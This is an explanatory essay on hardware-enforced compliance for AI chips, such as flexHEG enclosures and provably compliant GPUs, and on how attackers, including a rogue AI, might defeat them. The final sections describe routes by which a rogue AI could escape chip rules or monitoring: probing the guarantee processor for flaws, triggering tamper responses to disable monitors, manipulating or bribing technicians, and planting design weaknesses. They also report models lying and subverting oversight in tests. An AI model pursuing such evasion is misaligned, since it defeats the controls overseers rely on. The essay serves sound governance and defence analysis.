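# Hardware guarantees and AI attackers that can act in the physical world

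## What does a hardware compliance guarantee promise?

The most capable AI systems run on specialised chips, usually called AI accelerators or GPUs. Developers need thousands of them at once to train a leading model, and few companies can design or make them. This makes the chips a convenient place to enforce rules about AI, as several researchers have proposed. A hardware compliance guarantee is a promise, enforced by the chip and its casing, that the chip will run only computations that meet stated rules. A rule might cap the size of a training run, confine a chip to one country, or halt training when a model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities. The guarantee has to hold even against the chip owner, meaning the person, company or state that holds the chip and may want to escape its rules.

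Whether a hardware compliance guarantee holds depends on who attacks the hardware. Security engineers describe possible attackers in a threat model, which states who may attack a system and with what access, tools, time and aims. They have mostly designed tamper-resistant hardware to resist human attackers, who have budgets, staff and something to lose. But the rules exist partly because AI systems might escape human control, and such a system may gain physical reach, the ability to get physical work done through robots, hired people or suppliers. Would the guarantee hold against that attacker?

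### From proof to hardware

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro make the most ambitious version of the promise in *Provably safe systems* (2023). The paper starts from the fact that nobody, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but checking one is quick. The paper's example is a checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, which needs only 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI can therefore search for proofs while a small, trusted machine checks them, and nobody has to know whether the AI means well.

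Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis in which software comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Necula had modest properties in mind, such as a program never confusing one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to whatever a society decides to require of powerful AI. They propose enforcing these requirements with provable contracts, which are rules that secure hardware checks before it allows an action. Hardware governed by such a contract is called provably compliant. A provably compliant GPU would check each program's proof and refuse to run the program if the proof was missing or wrong. Further contracts would govern changes to the rules, for instance by fixing a voting procedure.

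Tegmark and Omohundro compare the result to a law of physics, saying that forbidden code could no more run on such a chip than a perpetual motion machine could run in our universe. An ordinary contract relies on the threat of punishment by a court, but with this one it would be "provably physically impossible for the system to violate the contract". They would put the same kind of control on drones, DNA synthesisers and the factories that make GPUs, so that a terrorist seeking an AI-designed virus would meet a barrier at every stage.

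A proof about a program shows what the program does only on a machine that behaves as the proof assumes. Someone who opens the machine and replaces the component that checks proofs can run whatever they like, even though every theorem is still true. The definition of a provable contract includes "secure hardware", so violating the contract is impossible only if the casing keeps attackers from tampering with the checker.

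### How a flexHEG works

The most detailed engineering proposal for such hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, commissioned a three-part study of it, published in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that rival states want assurance about each other's AI work, but no inspector exists whom they would all trust with the details. A sealed device of open design could do the job of such an inspector. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how to build one.

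Each AI chip sits in a sealed casing with its memory and a small second processor, called the guarantee processor. In the strongest design, all data and instructions entering or leaving must pass through the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne call a component in that position an interlock. It can monitor or block this traffic without anyone having to trust the AI chip's inner workings. It needs little computing power. Rechecking a sample of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip's arithmetic would take roughly the capacity of one of that chip's 192 processing blocks. A processor this small can have a public design. Outsiders can then scan randomly chosen units and compare them with the published plans to look for hardware trojans, which are malicious changes hidden in a chip during design or manufacture.

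The placement of the guarantee processor involves a trade-off between safety and speed of deployment. Building it into the AI chip makes its signals hardest to reach, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI development, counting from when the manufacturer started work. They therefore favour a replacement for the network interface controller, the part that connects a chip to the rest of the data centre. Other firms can already supply that part. However, a retrofitted component is easier for an attacker to disconnect, so the guarantee depends more on the casing.

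That casing is the secure enclosure, which has sensors that detect attempts to get at the chip inside. In one design, a fine conductive mesh runs through the walls, and drilling through it changes its electrical resistance. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes, and a battery keeps them working if someone cuts the power. Cooling is difficult because a modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out through a wall that should have no holes. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metallised foam that blocks any straight line into the enclosure, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop that exchanges heat at the wall.

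Almost all AI work looks like matrix multiplication from inside one device, so a single chip reveals little about the job it belongs to. The guarantee processors therefore need information about which chips are working together. Before a job starts, the operator declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its declared partners, either in a local table or from an outside authority that has to approve the cluster. It then generates a random session key, encrypts it so that only those partners can read it, and sends it to them. After that, all data leaving the casing is encrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between neighbouring chips would take about 3 percent of the computing power of an H100, an older NVIDIA chip.

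With these links, the devices can enforce a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations behind a model. Every guarantee processor keeps a log of operation counts, with one entry for each device whose work could have influenced the data it holds. It sends this log with outgoing data, and the receiver merges it into its own log, keeping the higher count for each device. Keeping a separate count for each device prevents double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000, but a single counter on the first chip would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and show 5,000.

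An owner might try to cheat by stopping training at the limit and feeding the partly trained model back in as if it were new outside data. To counter this, Petrie and Aarne would require outside data either to have an auditor's certificate or to be held for a waiting period before use. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a wait of three months, reaching 10^27 by repeated restarts would take at least thirty months. The rule slows this kind of cheating but doesn't prevent it, and that may be enough for a treaty.

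Rules also go out of date, so the guarantee processor accepts new ones when enough of a fixed group of parties have signed them, say any five of seven governments. An owner could decline to install an update, so the chip also needs a usage licence, a signed permission that expires, to keep working. Each licence can specify the oldest version of the rules that is still acceptable, so an owner with a three-month licence can avoid a new rule for three months at most. The licence can arrive by any channel, including by hand at a site with no internet connection. Enforcing its expiry requires a clock inside the enclosure that the owner cannot stop.

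David "davidad" Dalrymple, who originated flexHEG, imagined something closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's picture. His device would have no software bugs, be impervious to tampering, and enforce an internationally agreed set of rules entirely by itself, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, gave up much of this for early versions. They argue that nobody could justify so much trust in a technology before it had seen wide use, so occasional physical inspections are probably unavoidable, and inspectors need a register of owners and locations. For security, Petrie and Aarne accordingly require only that circumvention not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, so the guarantee works by deterrence, as a court's sanctions do.

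### Three promises under one name

A device like this is meant to do three things: keep a secret, report accurately what a chip has run, and block what the rules forbid. An attacker defeats each function in a different way, and the casing serves a different purpose for each.

Secrecy is the most brittle guarantee. The secret may be a cryptographic key or a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Petrie and Aarne point out that stealing such data might take only one compromised device, and nobody can recall a copied file. Finding a broken seal after the theft doesn't help. Secrecy requires tamper response, which means erasing keys or disabling the chip when someone interferes with it, and the erasure has to finish before the attacker reaches the memory. Petrie and Aarne also propose that every device send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that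 a missing signal prompts an investigation and an opened chip does not return to service unnoticed.

Truthful reporting depends on attestation, a signed statement from a chip about what it is and what it is running. In NVIDIA's commercial Fleet Intelligence service, for example, a program on the customer's server collects measurements from the GPU, and a certificate held on the device signs them. An NVIDIA server compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA recorded when it built the firmware, the low-level code that controls the chip, and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA supports this on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper chips. A pass shows that the firmware and settings are genuine, but not what the owner computed with them.

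Developers can record the computation itself with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator. Software there can sign a log of every program it loads. The owner can still run other programs outside the protected area, as Petrie and Aarne concede, so the method documents honest work but doesn't stop cheating. To show that a forbidden training run never took place, an owner must account for all the available chip time, with signed records of jobs that add up to the data centre's full capacity.

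For reporting, tamper evidence is enough, meaning that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find. Seals and cameras may provide this. Tamper evidence works against an owner who files false reports because that owner needs to look honest. Such an owner is a covert attacker, one who attacks only if it can stay undetected. Falsifying the records of a large training run means interfering with many chips, and each one adds a chance of discovery. But truthful reporting also depends on keeping the chip's signing key secret, because anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements in the chip's name.

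Location checks have the same dependence. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a fast enough reply shows that the chip is nearby. The check is usually precise enough to identify the country the chip is in. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the research institute IAPS, rates software for this as feasible and relatively cheap. But the timing locates whatever device holds the chip's identity key. If a smuggler can copy the key to a computer near the server, the smuggled chip will appear not to have moved.

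The promise to block forbidden work, which Tegmark and Omohundro describe, is the hardest to keep because it concerns the future. An overt attacker, such as a state that openly leaves a treaty, can break every seal in front of the inspectors and keep computing. The tamper response must then permanently disable the AI chip before anyone gets around the rules. Petrie and Aarne list several means: capacitors that send a destructive voltage through the circuits, microscopic antifuses that permanently change the wiring, or a layer of nanothermite that burns the chip's surface. Erasing the firmware that the chip needs to operate is less destructive but weaker, because an attacker who obtained that firmware once, perhaps from a disloyal employee of the manufacturer, could revive every chip.

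This attacker would need to free many chips, because one chip cannot train a leading model. Petrie and Aarne think that escaping usage licences might mean modifying thousands or even millions of devices. The outcome therefore depends on how much money and time it takes to open each one. They believe that states can probably defeat the best enclosures that existed in 2025, but found the cost per device difficult to estimate. A flaw in the guarantee software could remove this obstacle altogether, since an attacker might exploit it across a whole fleet without opening any devices.

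### What exists in late 2026

Companies and legislators have so far concentrated on reporting. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced its monitoring service, which is optional, read-only and now generally available, and said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. TechInformed, relaying Reuters, described a feature that estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. In the United States, Reuters reported in 2025 that Congressman Bill Foster wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored, would require only a way to tell whether a chip is somewhere it should not be. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill must not be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing.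 A House committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that negotiations over including it in the annual defence bill were still under way in mid-November, with a final text due in December. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Foster says NVIDIA representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's CSET in September 2026, judges tracking feasible, though with significant shortcomings and at a cost that is not trivial. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated timing-based location checks on H100 chips. The flexHEG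 prototype that Petrie and Aarne described in April 2025 measured a chip's power use at high resolution from outside the chip.

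## Which attackers is tamper-resistant hardware built to stop?

Long before AI chips existed, banks protected customers' PINs with devices that erased their secrets when someone opened them. In the 1970s Mikhail Atalla had the idea of managing PINs in a separate sealed computer, and banks adopted it because they doubted that commercial operating systems could keep PINs safe from bank staff. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering (2020), traces the history of the resulting device, the hardware security module. Early models were small computers in metal boxes, with switches that cut the power to the key memory when the lid opened. The hardest attacker to stop was the maintenance engineer, who could disable the switches on one visit and copy the keys on the next. Banks responded with better casings and a guard who watched the engineer work, though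 Anderson doubts that a guard on the minimum wage could tell a legitimate tool from a suspicious one.

In *Tamper Resistance* (1996), Anderson and Kuhn write that the critical question is always whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. If the opponent can't, fairly simple protection may be enough. A chip owner who wants to escape a hardware compliance guarantee has unsupervised access to thousands of devices, in a building the owner controls.

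### IBM's three classes

A white paper that IBM published in 1991 alongside its new 4753 security module sorted attackers into three classes. Clever outsiders are often very intelligent but may know too little about the system. They have moderately sophisticated equipment at best and tend to exploit existing weaknesses rather than create new ones. Knowledgeable insiders have specialist training, potential access to most of the system and, often, highly sophisticated instruments. Funded organisations can assemble teams with complementary skills, analyse a system in depth, design new attacks and use the most advanced tools. They may also employ insiders.

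Manufacturers used the classes as design targets. According to Anderson, a typical microcontroller was meant to stop clever outsiders, the early 4753 to stop knowledgeable insiders, and its successor, the 4758, to stop funded organisations.

The scheme works best when skill, money and equipment go together. By 2020 Anderson considered it a bit dated, because outsiders could rent equipment that once set funded organisations apart. A focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and redraw the wiring on a chip, cost several million dollars when Anderson and Kuhn wrote in 1996. By 2020 an attacker could rent one for about a hundred dollars an hour. Anderson thought skilled reverse engineers were still scarce.

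Attackers also needed a motive, and few capable people had one until satellite television adopted smartcards. Smartcard makers told Anderson that, until about 1995, none of their customers would pay for serious security. Broadcasters usually held film rights for only one or two countries, so they could not sell their cards elsewhere. Viewers across Europe had been picking up *Star Trek* from British satellites, but in 1993 it became encrypted and nobody in Germany could buy it legally, so many computer science students looked for flaws in the cards.

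### What certification demands

Most buyers cannot test a casing themselves, so they rely on certificates from licensed laboratories. The United States and Canada use FIPS 140-3, a standard published by NIST, the American standards agency, as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). NIST gives hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of the attackers it has in mind. The standard covers sensitive but unclassified information, and its primary goal is "to make the cost of any attack greater than the possible payoff".

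The standard has four levels. The table combines summaries of their physical requirements from the testing company atsec (2019) and the chipmaker AMD (*Physical Security*, 2024).

| Level | Physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | An opaque cover, and some means of showing that tampering has happened |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating that resists probing; sensors on covers and doors that trigger the erasure of secrets; identifiable seals; protection against, or testing under, abnormal operating conditions |
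| 4 | Sensors covering the entire enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal operating conditions; protection against deliberately induced faults |

The largest step is from level 3 to level 4, because the government adopted the first three of the six levels that IBM engineers had proposed and made the sixth its level 4. Anderson found that experts could often break level 3 devices easily. From the 1990s to 2019, many of the better commercial products aimed for an intermediate standard that people called "level 3.5". They were designed to keep out clever outsiders and to make attacks difficult for insiders and expensive for a funded organisation. FIPS 140-3 has since made level 3 somewhat stricter by adding the identifiable seals and the tests under abnormal conditions. NIST scheduled certificates under the previous version to move to its historical list after 21 September 2026.

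A flexHEG casing, with sensors throughout its walls, resembles FIPS level 4. But FIPS is meant to protect secrets, so it only requires a device to erase them when it detects tampering. A device could meet level 4 and still leave its processor in working order. Erasing the keys is enough for a bank, because a thief would be after the keys, but it would not stop a chip owner who wants the processor.

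NIST warns that meeting the standard does not ensure that a particular module is secure. Anderson reports that critics of the earlier versions also complained that FIPS tied its roles to people in companies rather than to other components of a system. The new version still grades devices partly by how strictly they identify their operator. It requires a role or an identity at level 2, an individual identity at level 3 and multi-factor authentication at level 4.

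### Scoring an attack

Certifiers who use Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, also score each attack by how much time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it needs. This score, called the attack potential, is meant to express the total effort behind a successful attack, according to *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A product is better if the best attack known against it requires more effort.

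An evaluator scores an attack on five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to the target, and equipment. The evaluator assigns points once for identification (working out the attack) and again for exploitation (carrying it out on another device), then adds the two scores. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), guidance that European certifiers share, separates these phases because an attack that was hard to discover may be easy to repeat once someone publishes a script. For larger devices in sealed boxes, which are closer to a flexHEG casing, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) adds a factor called the window of opportunity, roughly how long an attacker can work on the device before someone notices.

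The single total is less useful for AI chips than for bank cards. An owner who wants to defeat the protection on a fleet of chips has to do the identification work only once but must repeat the exploitation on every chip. A high total might come mostly from difficult research, after which the whole fleet could be easy to open. A fleet therefore needs a high score for exploitation. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor's design to be public so that rival states can inspect it. That would also make the knowledge factor easy for an attacker, so the difficulty would have to come from the other factors.

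### The IBM 4758

An attack on the IBM 4758 shows how these factors combine. The card cost about $4,000, sat inside an ordinary computer, and was the first commercial product to reach level 4 of the original FIPS standard. Its casing contained a urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductors. IBM set the sheet in a chemically similar material, so that someone cutting in would struggle even to find the conductors. An aluminium shield inside blocked radio emissions, and sensors detected X-rays and unusual temperatures. Anderson and his students worked hard to attack the card between 2000 and 2005 but never found a way through the hardware.

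In November 2001 Richard Clayton and Mike Bond, of the same Cambridge laboratory, published a way to get the keys out without breaching the casing, on a website called *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*. The weakness was in the Common Cryptographic Architecture, a banking program that IBM supplied free with the card and that took commands from the host computer. The program protected its most valuable keys with triple DES, a cipher whose key has two halves. If the halves are identical, the cipher is no stronger than ordinary DES, whose keys an attacker can find by trial and error. The program let strong keys leave the card encrypted under such a weak key, so an attacker who found the weak key could read them all.

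The attack needed little of the time, equipment and expertise that an evaluator counts. It took about twenty minutes alone with the card, two days of computation afterwards, and a standard $995 circuit board that could be programmed without specialist knowledge of hardware design. IBM's manual for the program was available online. Discovering the flaw required expert research, but repeating the attack did not, and the researchers warned of "a dishonest branch manager whose teenager has $995". Access was the difficult part, because the attacker needed a card in use at a real bank and a permission that perhaps three or four employees held. Clayton and Bond's *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* explains that the risk of discovery also left only a few days to finish the computation.

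None of this contradicted the certificate, because evaluators had validated the hardware and firmware to level 4 and the operating system to level 3 but, according to the University of Cambridge page, had not validated the banking program at all. The operating system had a formal proof of correctness, which did not help because the program running on it leaked the keys. In February 2002, IBM released a fix that divided the work of loading a key between people, so that no single employee could compromise it.

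Other expensive modules have failed in similar ways. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a memory error in a Gemalto module by feeding unexpected inputs to the emulator in its development kit. They wrote code that could install any firmware on the real device and download all its secrets. A flexHEG device would also take instructions from outside, including rule updates, licences and declarations of which chips will work together. Its owner could send them in combinations the designers never considered, and the casing would not protect against this.

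### The attackers in AI-chip proposals

The flexHEG study's appendix on threat models describes four kinds of attacker, starting with an AI company that wants to evade domestic regulation covertly. Petrie and Aarne expect such a company to involve only a few trusted employees, because it has to worry about whistleblowers. Random inspections would limit it to tampering that is hard to detect, or to tampering with a small number of chips that it could plausibly report as lost. It might prefer to buy information about a firmware flaw, because a flaw offers an innocent explanation if someone notices.

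They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent. Dozens of employees worked on modifications that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests, and they call it one of the larger known cases of this type of deception. The scandal also suggests that a company can draw more people into a fraud than "a small number of trusted employees".

A state that secretly breaks a treaty could use hundreds of specialists, because its security services do covert work anyway. It may also have helped to design the device. Petrie and Aarne imagine such a state steering the design towards a casing that is vulnerable to one kind of laser attack, a weakness that other parties would find very hard to rule out. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the same study, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that rival states design the casing together and justify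 each choice to one another. If they cannot cooperate, each bloc could build the casings for the other's chips. Both arrangements depend on rivalry to give each side a reason to look for the other's tricks. Aarne and Petrie also expect national intelligence agencies to hunt for violations.

A state that openly leaves a treaty no longer needs to hide its tampering. Petrie and Aarne think it might assign thousands of technical experts to find flaws, then set up a process for disabling the guarantee chip by chip. How many chips it got through would depend on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and money each chip took.

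In the remaining case, the owner is the defender and the attackers are thieves who want the owner's model weights. They may attack a data centre that serves the model to customers, or use a rogue employee at the site where the owner trains it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts attackers by resources instead. Commercial actors, in the lowest tier, mostly attack a system's logic, for instance by modifying weakly protected firmware or disguising their workloads. Well-resourced groups outside government, working from permissive jurisdictions, can add selective physical attacks, such as measuring a chip's power use to recover a key or disturbing its voltage while it checks a licence. Ansari adds that makers of confidential-computing systems generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. States, in the top tier, can edit circuits and reverse engineer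 whole chips.

Even so, Ansari considers it economically implausible for any state to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne treat the cost per chip as an open question. Much of the case for physical enforcement depends on that cost, but neither work gives a figure for it.

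Ansari concludes that hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for the two lower tiers and leave detectable evidence when a state cheats. He compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. The comparison fits a covert attacker, but not a state that has announced it is leaving the treaty.

### What these attackers have in common

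Nearly all of these attackers are organisations made up of people, and much of the protection comes from what such organisations find difficult.

Attackers have to find and pay skilled workers. IBM defines its top class of attackers by their ability to assemble a team, and Petrie and Aarne's scenarios grow from a handful of employees to hundreds of specialists and then thousands of experts. Attackers can rent machines, but they still need people who know where to cut. If an expert needs several days to open one chip, opening a hundred thousand may take more experts than a country has.

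Most attackers also have to keep their workers quiet. Each additional person might talk to a regulator, a journalist or a foreign intelligence service, which makes larger operations riskier. Banks exploit this risk by splitting a master key into two or three parts and giving them to different departments, so that stealing the key takes a conspiracy. IBM's repair of the 4758 software worked on the same principle. Anderson found that bank managers often defeated this protection by giving every part to the visiting engineer to save trouble. One dishonest engineer had them type the parts into a laptop that was recording the keystrokes.

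Fear of punishment affects where people attack as well as whether they do. Hackers could sell forged television cards openly in Ireland and Canada while those countries had no law against it. Canada, which did not ban the cards until 2002, also had many of the commercial laboratories that reverse engineered chips. Ansari's non-state groups also work from places that tolerate them. A government that leaves a treaty does not have to fear a court, but it may still fear sanctions or retaliation.

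Finally, the designers assume that an attacker will give up when an attack takes more resources than it is worth. NIST states that the goal of its standard is to make attacks not worthwhile. Petrie and Aarne also rely on deterrence, asking policymakers to judge whether flexHEG makes violations difficult and detectable enough to change a potential violator's calculation.

That judgement requires an estimate of what the attacker stands to gain. A bank can make one, because the money in the accounts behind its PINs sets a rough upper limit. Nobody has a comparable figure for a training run that might give one country a decisive lead over its rivals. Petrie and Aarne's standard also doesn't require flexHEG to deter everyone. That is reasonable when a rule covers many companies and a few violations do limited harm. But if the rule exists to prevent a single catastrophic training run, one violation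 could defeat it.

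## How does an AI attacker differ from a human chip owner?

A company or state that wants to remove the restrictions built into its chips already controls the building that houses them, but it lacks experts and people who will keep the work secret. An AI system acting on its own can do much of the expert analysis itself, but it starts with no way to physically handle the chips, no premises, and no legal standing to rent a laboratory.

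Most writers on hardware governance have planned for attackers that are companies or states. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) aimed for devices that would resist tampering even by state-level adversaries, and the threat models in the later flexHEG study and in Ansari's paper consist of firms, governments and criminals. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting leading AI developers, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe their main attacker as a state-backed operation on the scale of a thousand people, with skills years ahead of anything publicly known, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend.

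Tegmark and Omohundro instead treat the AI as the adversary, whether it acts alone or serves a malicious person. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) warned of both "a super intelligent adversary" and "a human using superintelligence against you". These attackers are very different, and there is a third kind that differs from both.

### Three kinds of AI attacker

A chip owner who uses AI as a tool has every advantage of a human owner, plus cheap expert labour. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen especially those attackers with few resources. For AI chips, this would make Ansari's tiers less distinct, because a company could attempt analysis that once required a state's laboratory.

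A rogue AI, one that acts against its operator's wishes, would have to work through hired people and suppliers. It might try to lift a limit on training, or to run copies of itself without a usage licence. In this case the chip owner may be on the defenders' side, with guards, cameras and staff between the AI and the hardware.

An AI with its own robots and factories would need no human help to tamper with its chips. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching Convergent Robotics, a robotics safety laboratory, warn that a system with physical access to its own hardware could remove its guardrails, and that in the extreme robots could build and maintain copies of themselves. They also report that models trained on large robot datasets still fail at unfamiliar object-handling tasks, although some newer ones cope with unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. Opening a casing full of sensors is much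 harder than tidying a bedroom. But the flexHEG study estimates that new chips will take up to 7.9 years to displace old ones, so a design begun now may have to withstand the robots of the mid-2030s.

### Skill, labour and time

Breaking into a sealed device takes several kinds of knowledge. The Joint Interpretation Library's guidance on security boxes has a top grade, "Multiple Expert", for attacks that need experts in strictly different fields, such as chemistry and microelectronics. A company has to recruit each of these experts, while one AI model may have expertise in all the fields. Tegmark and Omohundro tell designers to expect that every artificial general intelligence will hack systems and break codes as well as the best human hackers do now. But the guidance defines an expert partly by professional experience with milling machines, drills and X-ray equipment. An AI can tell a technician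 where to drill, but the technician still has to stop the drill before it reaches the mesh. So an AI is better placed than a human team to do the analysis but worse placed to do the bench work, at least until robots can do it.

An AI can easily add analysts. Recruiting a thousand specialists would take an organisation years, but a developer can start a thousand copies of a model as soon as it has the computing power to run them. An owner of AI chips already has plenty of computing power, while a rogue AI would have to steal or rent it, and the hardware's operator might notice the missing capacity. In both cases, someone still has to handle each chip, and extra copies don't supply that physical labour.

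Using several copies of an AI also speeds up analysis. Certifiers count a working day as 8 hours and a month as 180 hours. They divide the elapsed time of unattended steps by three, because a computer can work day and night. On those figures, an AI working continuously at human speed would finish a month's analysis in seven and a half days, and several copies could divide up any parts that don't depend on one another. According to the Joint Interpretation Library's smartcard guidance, evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, so an AI could easily spend more hours looking for a flaw than they did. Bench work speeds up much less, because extra copies can't shorten steps such as waiting for epoxy to harden, an example given in the guidance.

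Patience helps an attacker only while the secret stays useful. The smartcard guidance describes a card with its own key, which the issuer cancels within days of a reported loss. An attacker who needs a week to extract that key gains nothing, but a key shared by the whole system may be worth a year's work. The guidance suggests three to five years as a cautious general limit, roughly the time before issuers replace a generation of cards. Using AI doesn't change how long an owner can wait. A rogue AI doesn't get bored or resign, but it may have less time than a human team because its developer could retrain or replace it.

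### Secrecy and punishment

Human attackers often keep discoveries from one another. The smartcard guidance assumes the worst case, in which whoever works out an attack shares it with everyone who wants to use it, though it notes in a footnote that rival criminal organisations might not. Copies of one model have less reason to compete, and one copy can send a working script to all the others at once, so the worst case is a fair description of an AI attacker.

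A chip owner who replaces employees with AI still runs the risk of being reported. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) includes whistleblowing among the behaviours that researchers have seen in tests, where models tried to report information without telling the people who had deployed them. If the owner puts such a model to work on its chips, the model might report the project to a regulator. The owner could choose a model without this tendency or retrain one to remove it, which an employer can't do with staff.

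Human conspirators can meet in private, but copies of a rogue AI communicate through computers that somebody else controls, and the operator can record everything. Pistillo and colleagues note that in tests, models have lied and tried to subvert oversight, so recording helps only if someone trustworthy examines the records.

Punishment still deters an owner who uses AI much as it did before, because the owner has money, staff or territory to lose. A rogue AI is harder to deter. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that moral emotions and the legal system restrain people but need not restrain an AI. Its operator can threaten to shut it down or retrain it, but the effect depends on the AI's goals, which nobody can yet verify. An AI due to be replaced soon would have little to lose from being discovered and might have a reason to act early. The technicians a rogue AI hires can still go to prison,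 so the law can constrain the operation somewhat.

### Access, equipment and helpers

An owner has unsupervised physical access to its chips whether or not it uses AI. A rogue AI may be able to send instructions to a chip but not touch it. To get a chip into a lab, it has to persuade someone to remove one from a guarded building or buy one elsewhere. A purchased chip is good enough for research, but buying it doesn't remove the restrictions on the chips in the data centre. An AI with its own factories has the same access as an owner to the chips on its premises, but no special access to anyone else's.

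A human chip owner can buy or rent an ion beam workstation. A rogue AI with money can rent time on one, but the laboratory will ask for a customer's name and a sample, which somebody has to deliver. An AI would be better placed than a human owner only if it already had well-equipped laboratories, and it would first have had to buy or build the machines.

The rogue AI's greatest weakness is its need for helpers, because any courier, technician or supplier can notice something odd and report it. The AI could split the job so that no helper understood its purpose. For example, one person might ship a circuit board, and another might drill into what looked like an ordinary test sample. But splitting the job also increases the number of people who could become suspicious.

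An AI attacker's most useful helper would be someone who already works in the data centre and has the access the AI lacks. Tegmark and Omohundro think AI will probably be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and warn that giving a small group great power makes its members targets. A guarantee that depends on two or three trusted maintenance workers makes those workers targets in the same way.

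### The AI as an insider in its own hardware

A human owner attacks the casing from outside, but an AI may already be running inside it, on the chip whose rules it is trying to escape. From there it could send the guarantee processor unusual traffic, time the replies and search for software flaws without triggering the casing's sensors. The attack on the IBM 4758 also used commands that the device accepted. However, running on the AI chip does not by itself give the AI control of the guarantee processor, which is separate hardware with a design small enough for people to check.

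An AI could also use the tamper response against the defenders. Human owners avoid setting it off because it ruins expensive chips. Tegmark and Omohundro favour destructive elements because they make physical attacks less rewarding, but acknowledge that an attacker could trigger them deliberately to disable hardware. A rogue AI might do this to the chips that run the software monitoring it, if it had copies of itself elsewhere.

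An AI that helped to design the chip could do more damage than one that only runs on it. The flexHEG study relies on rival states to search a shared design for weaknesses planted by the other side. This is less reliable if both states use the same AI model, or closely related ones, because a model that had planted a weakness could also overlook it during the review. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write proofs but not the checker that verifies them. A similar rule for hardware would keep AI out of the tools that compare finished chips with the published plans.

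Security standards have begun to treat AI models as potential insider threats. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires the general-purpose AI developers that sign it to protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves to outside systems or sabotage work. It prescribes background checks for staff, isolated environments for models, and checks for tampering in training data. Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned models "a distinct form of insider threat". They say defences against state attackers largely cover this threat, and their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI.

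Some of the draft's general measures would still hinder a rogue AI. Chips with direct access to the most sensitive models are allowed to run only signed code, and AI models have to run their experiments elsewhere. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth slows the theft of a model even when other protections fail. In the restricted zones, staff with the highest clearance work in pairs, so a rogue AI would have to win over two people instead of one.

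American government programmes are further behind. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network explain that an insider is someone with authorised access who does harm, on purpose or by accident. A model on a classified network can meet that description, but most existing frameworks refer to "a person" or "personnel" and so may not cover it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, for the first time since 2020, as AI agents were spreading through organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

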